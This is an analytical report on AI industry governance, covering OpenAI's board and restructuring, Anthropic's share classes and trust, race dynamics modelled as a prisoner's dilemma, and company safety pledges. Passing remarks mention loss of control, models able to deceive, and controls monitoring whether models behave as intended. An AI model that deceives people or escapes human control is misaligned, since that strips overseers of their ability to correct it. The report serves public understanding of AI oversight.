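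In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao likens OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires. In her account, they claim resources that do not belong to them, including artists' and writers' work, and exploit poorly paid data workers. She argues that they also dominate the production of knowledge by employing or funding many of the researchers who could criticise them, and that they justify all this as a civilising mission in which a good empire has to beat an evil one. Hao accepts that the companies do not practise the open violence of colonial rule. Her comparison is most useful for showing how separate complaints about data, labour and research fit together, and less useful for judging which decisions a private company could properly make.

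Hao has also taken the argument to public meetings, speaking in October 2026 at the People's AI Assembly in New York, which the AI Now Institute co-hosted. According to the institute's *Press* page, the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued there that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable and that public officials should hold the companies accountable.

Long-term researchers more often treat concentrated power as a hazard that makes a catastrophe more likely or more severe. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), Bengio lists it as a global threat alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and says that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". He warns that even if researchers solve alignment, an AI that reliably obeys its owners could help them dominate everyone else. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer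 Yoshua Bengio says*, he predicts that the temptation to abuse such power will be so great that only "incredibly strong institutions" can contain it.

Bengio also connects private control with the race between companies, which he says makes restraint hard. At a 2026 summit in Copenhagen, he said that the only way out was democracy, with common rules for all the companies (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*).

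The two groups would react differently to a cautious monopoly. If one developer bought all its rivals, ended the race and tested every model for years before release, a long-term researcher who mainly feared accidents might welcome it. Near-term researchers would see it as completing the concentration of control they had warned about. Bengio would have reasons to support it and to oppose it, since he fears both the race and what its winner could do.

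### OpenAI's board and its charity

OpenAI's founders tried to deal with the problem of private control from the start. They set up OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, and when it later created a business to raise money, the non-profit's board stayed in charge. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Sam Altman helped design this arrangement, which was meant to protect the development of powerful AI from market pressure.

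In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, campaigned for his return. Five days after the firing, he was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out, because the company depended on people with a financial stake in his return. This gave long-term researchers reason to doubt that a board could stop a dangerous project if stopping it would cost investors and staff a lot of money. Even if the directors had prevailed, their legitimacy would still have been disputed, because the public had not elected them either and could not make them explain their decision.

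OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have moved control from the charity to a for-profit company. Two campaigns against the plan formed in April 2025, and both appealed to California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state.

The first was a petition from more than fifty organisations. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the signatories included the Teamsters' public affairs council in California, the United Domestic Workers union, the racial justice group Color of Change and several large foundations. They wanted the charity to receive full value for whatever it gave up. The second was an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. *Not for Private Gain* (2025) argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI. Fortune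 counted more than thirty experts among its signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed, and so did Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. Other signatories included the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, who like Hinton are Nobel laureates.

Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* explains how the two demands differ. The letter's signatories opposed the transfer whatever the charity was paid. If the charity's control protects people from dangerous AI, a payment cannot replace it, because money does not let the charity halt a model. A group concerned mainly with recovering charitable wealth for Californians, however, could reasonably accept a high enough price.

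In May, OpenAI's lawyers replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and that OpenAI remained committed to its founding principles. By then OpenAI had announced that the non-profit would keep control after all, but the critics wanted to know what that control would mean in practice. In August the two campaigns helped organise a joint letter demanding more transparency, which more than a hundred people and groups signed, according to Encode (2025).

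The restructuring went through in October 2025, after OpenAI reached agreements with both attorneys general. The charity kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general were able to influence the outcome only because OpenAI had started as a charity, and they would not have had this power over an ordinary start-up.

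The dispute continued in May 2026, when the labour and non-profit coalition now called EyesOnOpenAI asked California to revisit its agreement with OpenAI after new evidence emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, as Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports. In a July commentary for Fortune (2026), the coalition warned investors that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls onto the stock market. A critic whom Fortune (2026) interviewed in June thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the structure if it made shares hard to sell at a good price.

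### Anthropic's founders and trustees

During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its governance, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she thought it could. She still supported the attempt to build safeguards into the company's structure.

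Anthropic published a more elaborate version of that structure on 26 October 2026, in the filing for its stock-market listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | At most 49.9% on most matters | Yes |
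| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to vote the company's single Class F share. Even if every Class A share backed a proposal to publish more about the company's data centres, four founders could defeat it by 50.1% to 49.9%. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split in proportion to the Class A votes. The share disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days.

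The founders' control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Based on the holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they have about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce the concentration of wealth among the founders. But Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% and keep the same say over the controlling vote, so giving away equity does not reduce the concentration of power.

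The trust has five seats, one vacant. Its chair is the global health leader Neil Shah, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can replace most of the board. Because the trust chooses that majority, Anthropic is exempt from some stock-exchange rules on independent committees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominations and governance committee.

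Anthropic defends the arrangement as protection for its mission. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, it called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing and warned investors that its decisions might lower the value of their shares. This is a serious response to what happened at OpenAI, where people with money at stake overruled a board. If Anthropic's founders wanted to delay a dangerous model, outside shareholders could not outvote them.

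But the structure protects bad decisions as well as good ones. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must consider the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders with large enough stakes can sue directors who neglect that duty, but the affected people cannot. The public does not elect the founders or the trustees. The arrangement makes the executives less answerable to investors without making them more answerable to anyone outside the company.

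Investors might still put some pressure on AI companies. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), a commentary in The Korea Times, argues that the listing could give investors a reason to demand openness about safety. It proposes rules like those the United States adopted for financial reporting in 2002, which require managers to assess their companies' internal controls and, at many companies, require independent auditors to check them. Such audits could catch failures that executives would prefer to hide. However, investors care most about failures that cost the company money, and many of the harms that near-term researchers study don't affect its finances.

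### Who would control a slowdown

When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, Sara Hooker questioned their right to set the pace for everyone else. Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, told NDTV that large companies were in effect claiming that right, and she expected unequal access to AI as a result. She also objected to any company that wants development to stop but exempts itself because it considers itself the only responsible one.

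Hooker's objection is strong against a private agreement, because the companies that signed it could keep their best models for internal use while telling smaller developers to wait. It is weaker against a limit on only the most capable systems, which would restrain the leaders most and give others time to catch up. Hooker would probably still question the purpose of such a limit, since she does not find extinction a credible risk.

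In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio also dismisses each American developer's claim that only it would deploy AI morally. He wants governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines and aviation. Developers would have to prove to independent experts that a system is safe before training or deploying it. That would take the final decision away from the companies, but it could strengthen the largest of them, which can most easily afford the tests, lawyers and insurance.

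A single international project would concentrate control even more. Bengio told Nicholas Thompson, in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, that he would develop safe, powerful AI "like a Manhattan project", but one that served the whole world and was not for war or domination. The original was a secret military programme, so the comparison fits the scale he wants better than the kind of control. Near-term researchers who have studied police and military uses of AI would have good reason to ask which governments ran the project and who could inspect it.

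The opposite approach is to spread the technology by publishing models' weights, the numbers that determine how they work, so that anyone can run and alter them. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a 2025 talk, Bengio acknowledged that this shares power and helps safety research, including his own. He also warned that once such models become dangerous, nobody can keep them from people who want to do harm, because users can remove the safeguards. Someone who mainly fears monopoly may accept that risk, but someone who thinks a single misused model could kill millions would not, even if the alternative leaves power in fewer hands.

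Bengio proposes putting the concentrated power under shared control through international agreements and independent oversight. He knows this is difficult, and in his October essay he recalled that the United States offered in 1946 to place atomic weapons under international control, but that the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

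## The argument that a responsible company must stay ahead

AI companies say that they cannot be the first to leave the race, and Anthropic has gone further by arguing that a careful company should stay in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic instead aimed to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that its rivals would start to compete on safety.

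The argument has three steps. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not a careful company takes part. It is therefore better for a careful company to lead than a careless one. And because a company that falls behind loses its influence, the careful one has to keep pace. Jacob Coxon described similar thinking among his former colleagues when he resigned from Anthropic. In a statement printed in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build powerful AI themselves.

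Fear of AI strengthens this argument up to a point, because the more dangerous the technology looks, the more it seems to matter who builds it first.

### Testing the three steps

There is good evidence that other companies would continue if one withdrew. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American AI companies are at most a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would probably have equally capable models by the summer.

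But "it is coming anyway" can also mean that a company's choices do not affect when it comes, which is much harder to believe. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, which he called a substantial delay. If a delay of six weeks matters, so does speeding up by six weeks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

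Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticising technology executives' manifestos, rejects the first step. Like Müller and Spielkamp, he denies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the future of AI is inevitable, arguing that regulation and money determine which uses of a technology are profitable. He and Amodei are partly talking about different decision-makers. A company planning next year's models has to take its rivals and current law largely as given, but a legislature does not, so "it is coming anyway" is a poor reason for a government not to regulate the companies.

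The second step depends on how much difference care can make. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they will hold it back, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction very seriously, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he calls Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no existing method could control such a system, it makes no difference which company builds it. So the second step works only if alignment is hard enough that a careless company would fail but easy enough that a careful one could succeed while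 racing.

A careful company can increase the risk of catastrophe by joining the AI race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it won the race, and a careful one a 10% chance. If the careful company has a one-in-three chance of winning, its entry lowers the overall risk from 20% to about 16.7%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, adding five percentage points to every company's risk, the overall risk rises to about 21.7%, which is worse than if the careful company had stayed out. If its example also lowers its rivals' risk by three points, the overall risk falls to about 19.7%, slightly below the original 20%.

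In general, the careful company reduces the risk if

p·d + (1 − p)·i > a

where p is its chance of being first, d is how much safer it is than its rivals, i is how much safer its example makes them, and a is the risk that the faster race adds. Nobody has measured these quantities. Anthropic's defenders tend to think i is large, and its critics tend to think a is.

The third step is the weakest, because a company does not obviously need to be in the lead to have influence. In October 2026 the safety campaigner Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about Anthropic, including its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied, and Mowshowitz reprinted much of the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that episode better but maintained that its influence on other companies was "hugely more effective" from the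 frontier. That supports staying close to the leader, but not setting the pace. A company convinced only by this step could let its rivals release each new generation of models first and then catch up.

### A race that leaves both companies worse off

Race dynamics are competitive pressures that push each developer to move faster or take less care than it would without competitors. An example with two companies shows how they work. The payoffs are illustrative and represent whatever the companies value, including profit, influence and their own safety. Each pair lists company A's payoff first.

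| What the companies do | With no charge for racing | With a charge of 2 for racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both slow | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B slows | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| A slows, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

With no charge, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing if B slows. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is therefore the best choice for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the leading AI companies.

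Now suppose any company that races incurs a penalty of 2 units. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and nothing by racing. Slowing becomes the better choice in both cases, so both companies slow and neither is penalised. The penalty might be a fine, damages awarded by a court or the loss of a licence.

Since racing was better by one unit, any charge above 1 would deter it, provided the companies expected to pay. If a regulator caught only 40% of the companies that raced, a charge of 2 would average 0.8, which is less than the gain from racing. The charge also has to apply to everyone. If A has to pay it and B does not, A slows and gets 1 while B races and gets 4.

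Long-term researchers who criticise the companies mostly accept that these firms face something like the situation in the first column. They conclude that no company can safely stop alone, so they want rules or agreements that bind all the leading developers at once. Staff at several companies took the same view in a 2026 petition on pacing development, blaming "intense competitive pressure". On this account, a manager who keeps racing may be making the best of a bad position, but has no such excuse if they also lobby against strong common rules, which would let the companies stop racing.

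Near-term researchers have reason to object that the table includes only the two companies. Suppose that each company that races also does 3 units of harm to other people, for example through poorly tested products or data centres that strain a town's water supply. When both race, the companies gain a total of 4 and everyone else loses 6. Slowing down may not remove all of this harm. A company could spend an extra year on a hiring system and still sell one that misjudges Black applicants. The best result for both companies is therefore not necessarily one that the public should accept.

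Near-term critics also object to treating the payoffs as fixed. Investors decide how much to reward speed, managers decide whose money to take and on what terms, and the law determines which harms a company has to pay for. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do far more to hold AI companies liable for the harms their products cause. Part of the charge in the example may therefore already be law but not yet enforced.

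Slowing down alone may also hurt a company less than the companies have suggested. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the only step Anthropic promised in September to take on its own was to let in outside evaluators. Any actual slowing depended on its competitors and on governments. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for them, and its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay.

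That is weak evidence, though. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software developer's newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless of the delay. It adds that outsiders cannot check the delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the old start date and the new one. Anthropic had also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. Six weeks may also have been too short to do the company much harm.

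### Zarkesh's letter

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so it doesn't matter whether a company trusts its rival. Trust becomes decisive if the danger grows. Suppose racing alone is now so risky that it is worth 2 instead of 4, and the other payoffs are the same as before the charge. Each company would then prefer to slow if the other slows (3 against 2) and to race if the other races (2 against 1). If q is the probability that the rival will slow, slowing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, on average, while racing is worth 2. A company should therefore slow if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to slow. Two companies that each expect the other to race will both race, even though both would prefer that they both slow.

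*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes a similar case in a more elaborate model. The model varies the gap in capability between two racers, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on these, both racers pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. In a fourth case, which the preprint calls "Trust", both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will take advantage.

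Shaya Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has made this fear worse. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left about three months before he released an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, on 1 December 2026. Zarkesh (2026) writes that he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

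Zarkesh argues that people who believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He does not accuse Amodei or his staff of bad faith. He found that Anthropic required a very strong justification for any decision that might make it fall behind.

By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build more capable successors that then do the same. He also points out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if certain conditions were met.

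Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and helping Chinese developers, who can use distillation to train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. He doesn't estimate the size of these effects. OpenAI and Google would have competed with each other anyway, so nobody can simply attribute their speed to Anthropic.

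Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead, so if it came to think better of OpenAI, it would find its own speed harder to defend. Zarkesh says individuals face the same incentive. He had been proud of his work, and as he saw other companies come to share Anthropic's worries, he found it harder to dismiss the thought that the work had made the world worse. He did not see how motivated his reasoning had been until he left.

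Anthropic's distrust may still be justified. Many of its founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and a convenient belief can also be true. But Zarkesh gives Anthropic a reason to check its belief against outside evidence. He points to OpenAI's decision on 22 November to publish its models' pretraining losses as a possible basis for agreeing on a pace. These losses measure how well a model predicts text, and companies normally guard them closely. Zarkesh calls the publication an olive branch because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He also admits that the measure is a rough guide to danger and that OpenAI may expect to benefit from an agreement based on it.

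Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices, including delaying a model and moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety. Faisal (2026), citing Business Insider, reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

### Earlier doubts among safety researchers

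Long-term researchers already had these doubts when Anthropic was much smaller. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes their movement had made, the experts often said it had fed a race by supporting the leading AGI companies. Concern about safety had played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, but five of the experts thought it was probably bad that the three companies existed. Daniel Filan said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

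Three of them said the field was too close to the companies. Many safety researchers worked for the companies, which gave them a reason to want their employer to reach AGI first, and their contracts restricted what they could say about their employer, in some cases for life. Adam Gleave wanted more people in independent posts, such as university jobs, who were not afraid to criticise the companies.

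Opinions were mixed. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because releasing ChatGPT widely had given the world experience of AI and made policymakers pay attention. Filan accepted that a movement needs some people working inside companies and others pressing from outside, and he found it hard to say which works better. Three of the experts thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

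The interviews show that senior people in the field were questioning the stay-ahead argument well before the alarming incidents of 2026, but they cannot show how common each view was. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and it included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff would probably have been among the companies' harshest critics. The interviewer also did not raise every subject with everyone, so although only five of the seventeen interviewees said the companies' existence was bad, others may have agreed.

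### China, research and influence

China is the obvious example of a competitor that an American charge on racing would not reach. Amodei warned in January 2026 that autocratic states could use powerful AI for repression and that democracies had to outpace them, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In November he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic has put this position ahead of some of its commercial interests. It refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, even when they operate from other countries, and it supports limits on chip exports that some of its own business partners oppose.

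Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but in *The Race to What?* (2026) he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would involve, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

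Competition with China is a serious objection to a long halt by one country. It is a much weaker justification for the present race between American companies, since it matters little to Beijing whether Anthropic or OpenAI is in front. American companies could also use their lead of six to twelve months to work on safety without falling behind. And some of what they gain by hurrying will reach Chinese developers anyway through distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another.

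Chip controls may not be the best way to change China's behaviour. The New Indian Express reports that in the KU Leuven model, a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that restricting its chips does not make it stop. The column notes that Amodei's September essay had three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The model is a simplification, and chip controls could still gain time. But if the model is roughly right, persuading Chinese leaders of the danger would improve safety more than staying ahead of them.

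A second defence is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, and he compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Some independent-minded researchers agreed with him about the research. In the 2024 interviews, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on weak models. Evan Hubinger, who already worked at Anthropic, said that experimental work had become much easier as models grew smarter.

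They are probably right about the history, but this defence shows only that someone has to build such models and that safety researchers need access to them, not that the researchers' own employer has to be first. Anthropic has invited in outside evaluators who are supposed to get access much like an employee's without building anything. Amodei's latest argument also weakens the case for hurrying to the next model, because it suggests that researchers already have plenty to study. He now describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight and thinks another year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

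The last defence is influence over other companies' norms, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also cites Anthropic's part in California's AI safety law and its decision to hold its Mythos models back from general release from February to June 2026 while it strengthened safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks that decision lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months.

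These are real costs, but they do not show how far other companies changed. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it said it had hoped its policy would lead others to adopt similar ones and suggested that this had not happened. Anthropic also argued that a pause by careful developers alone could make the world less safe. By dropping the pledge, it followed its competitors on the most important point, where it had been trying to lead by example.

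Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, argues that a company known for worrying about AI makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, took the other side in a debate with him and thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem. But even Miles said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence, according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practices, and draws other companies into both.

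Zarkesh wants Anthropic to keep trying to influence the industry, but doubts it can succeed while treating the industry as an enemy. In a later passage of his letter, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 quotes in *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, he complains that Amodei gave OpenAI's disclosure a single sentence in his November essay. He writes that it is hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you hoped to influence. He would like Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

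## Company promises and the researchers who leave

A company can lead its industry by example only if outsiders can tell its real sacrifices from its publicity. Near-term researchers call it ethics washing when a company presents principles, advisory boards or research teams that change little about what it does as ethical restraint. Long-term researchers use a newer, parallel term, safetywashing, for pledges or research that a company presents as making AI safer when they do little or nothing to make it so.

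The older term caught on around 2019. That April the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, complained that the group had drawn up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and then dropped the phrase after industry members objected. The same month Google dissolved an outside ethics council nine days after announcing it, because its staff had protested against one of the members. Safetywashing can be harder to spot. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could pass off a more capable model as a safer one. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) complained that companies advertise their models as safer than the alternatives when the models hardly differ on the largest risks.

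Three questions help to separate washing from real restraint and to judge how much weight to put on a promise. Does the company give up anything to keep the pledge, such as sales, time or control? Can outsiders check whether the company has kept it? Does the company still keep it when a competitor refuses to do the same? A sincere company may fail this test, and passing it doesn't make a company safe, because even a precaution that requires sacrifice may be too weak for the danger.

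### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Like other developers' safety frameworks, it tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards are not ready.

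The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that commitment. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. But it moved more expensive measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model, into a list of industry-wide recommendations that it says it cannot commit to following alone.

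Anthropic still promises, in two situations, to delay a model that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This would rarely apply, because Amodei puts American developers at most a few months apart. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk, so a single competitor that could not show this would release Anthropic from the second promise.

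Anthropic said it made the change partly because the evidence of risk was unclear. It had expected the thresholds to produce clear alarms that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic also said that Washington had turned against regulation and that no company could meet the strictest security standard without government help.

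The main reason, though, was competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had joined OpenAI's board in 2017 to make that company more careful, led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

The old policy was fairly demanding. It made Anthropic build filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, so it was more than safetywashing. But the most demanding part was the commitment to pause, and Anthropic removed it before ever having to act on it.

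Outsiders can now check some things better and others worse. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models if they pose significant extra risks, and the company must explain why it went ahead with each model. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcome this but point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy at first required independent review only in narrow circumstances, but in April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request independent reviews and approve the reviewers.

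Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows the company grading its own progress. In February, Anthropic set a goal that by January 2027 it would be able to find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders who compete for its cash rewards. In October, it announced that it had met the goal early, after comparing its automated system with the results of the reward programme. The goal was specific and the company published the comparison, but Anthropic had set the goal, run the test and judged the result itself.

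The pause pledge plainly did not hold up under competition, and it may never have been as firm as it looked. Williams and Freund found a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The second version of the policy had broadened this exception. Many people still understood the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety commitment worthless.

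Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to favour it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. If it had kept the pledge and then used the escape clause, it would have had reason to argue that each new model added only a little risk, even when that was untrue. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if competition is the real obstacle. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

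A revision in April made explicit that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. It did so in November, when it delayed its next model, though nobody could have held it to that delay in advance. Its newer proposals show the same gap between what it recommends and what it will do alone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

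### The White House accord

If competition is what breaks promises, companies could try making them together. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new official term for AI of every kind. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for his company xAI. The other three were the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that each developer should have:

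1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord requires more change from some signatories than from others. Anthropic's February policy already provided for an officer in charge of safety commitments, regular internal reviews, a yearly outside review of its procedures and reports to the board, so the accord requires little more of it. xAI would have to change a lot. In July, the safety index's reviewers found that it had no advisory, audit or oversight body and no defined authority for safety decisions.

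The accord's weak point is checking compliance. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. If a company picks and pays its own auditor, who has no fixed standard to apply, the audit could be rigorous or nearly useless. Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), and thought it better than companies grading only their own. Both groups of researchers would prefer a law requiring companies to admit outside evaluators.

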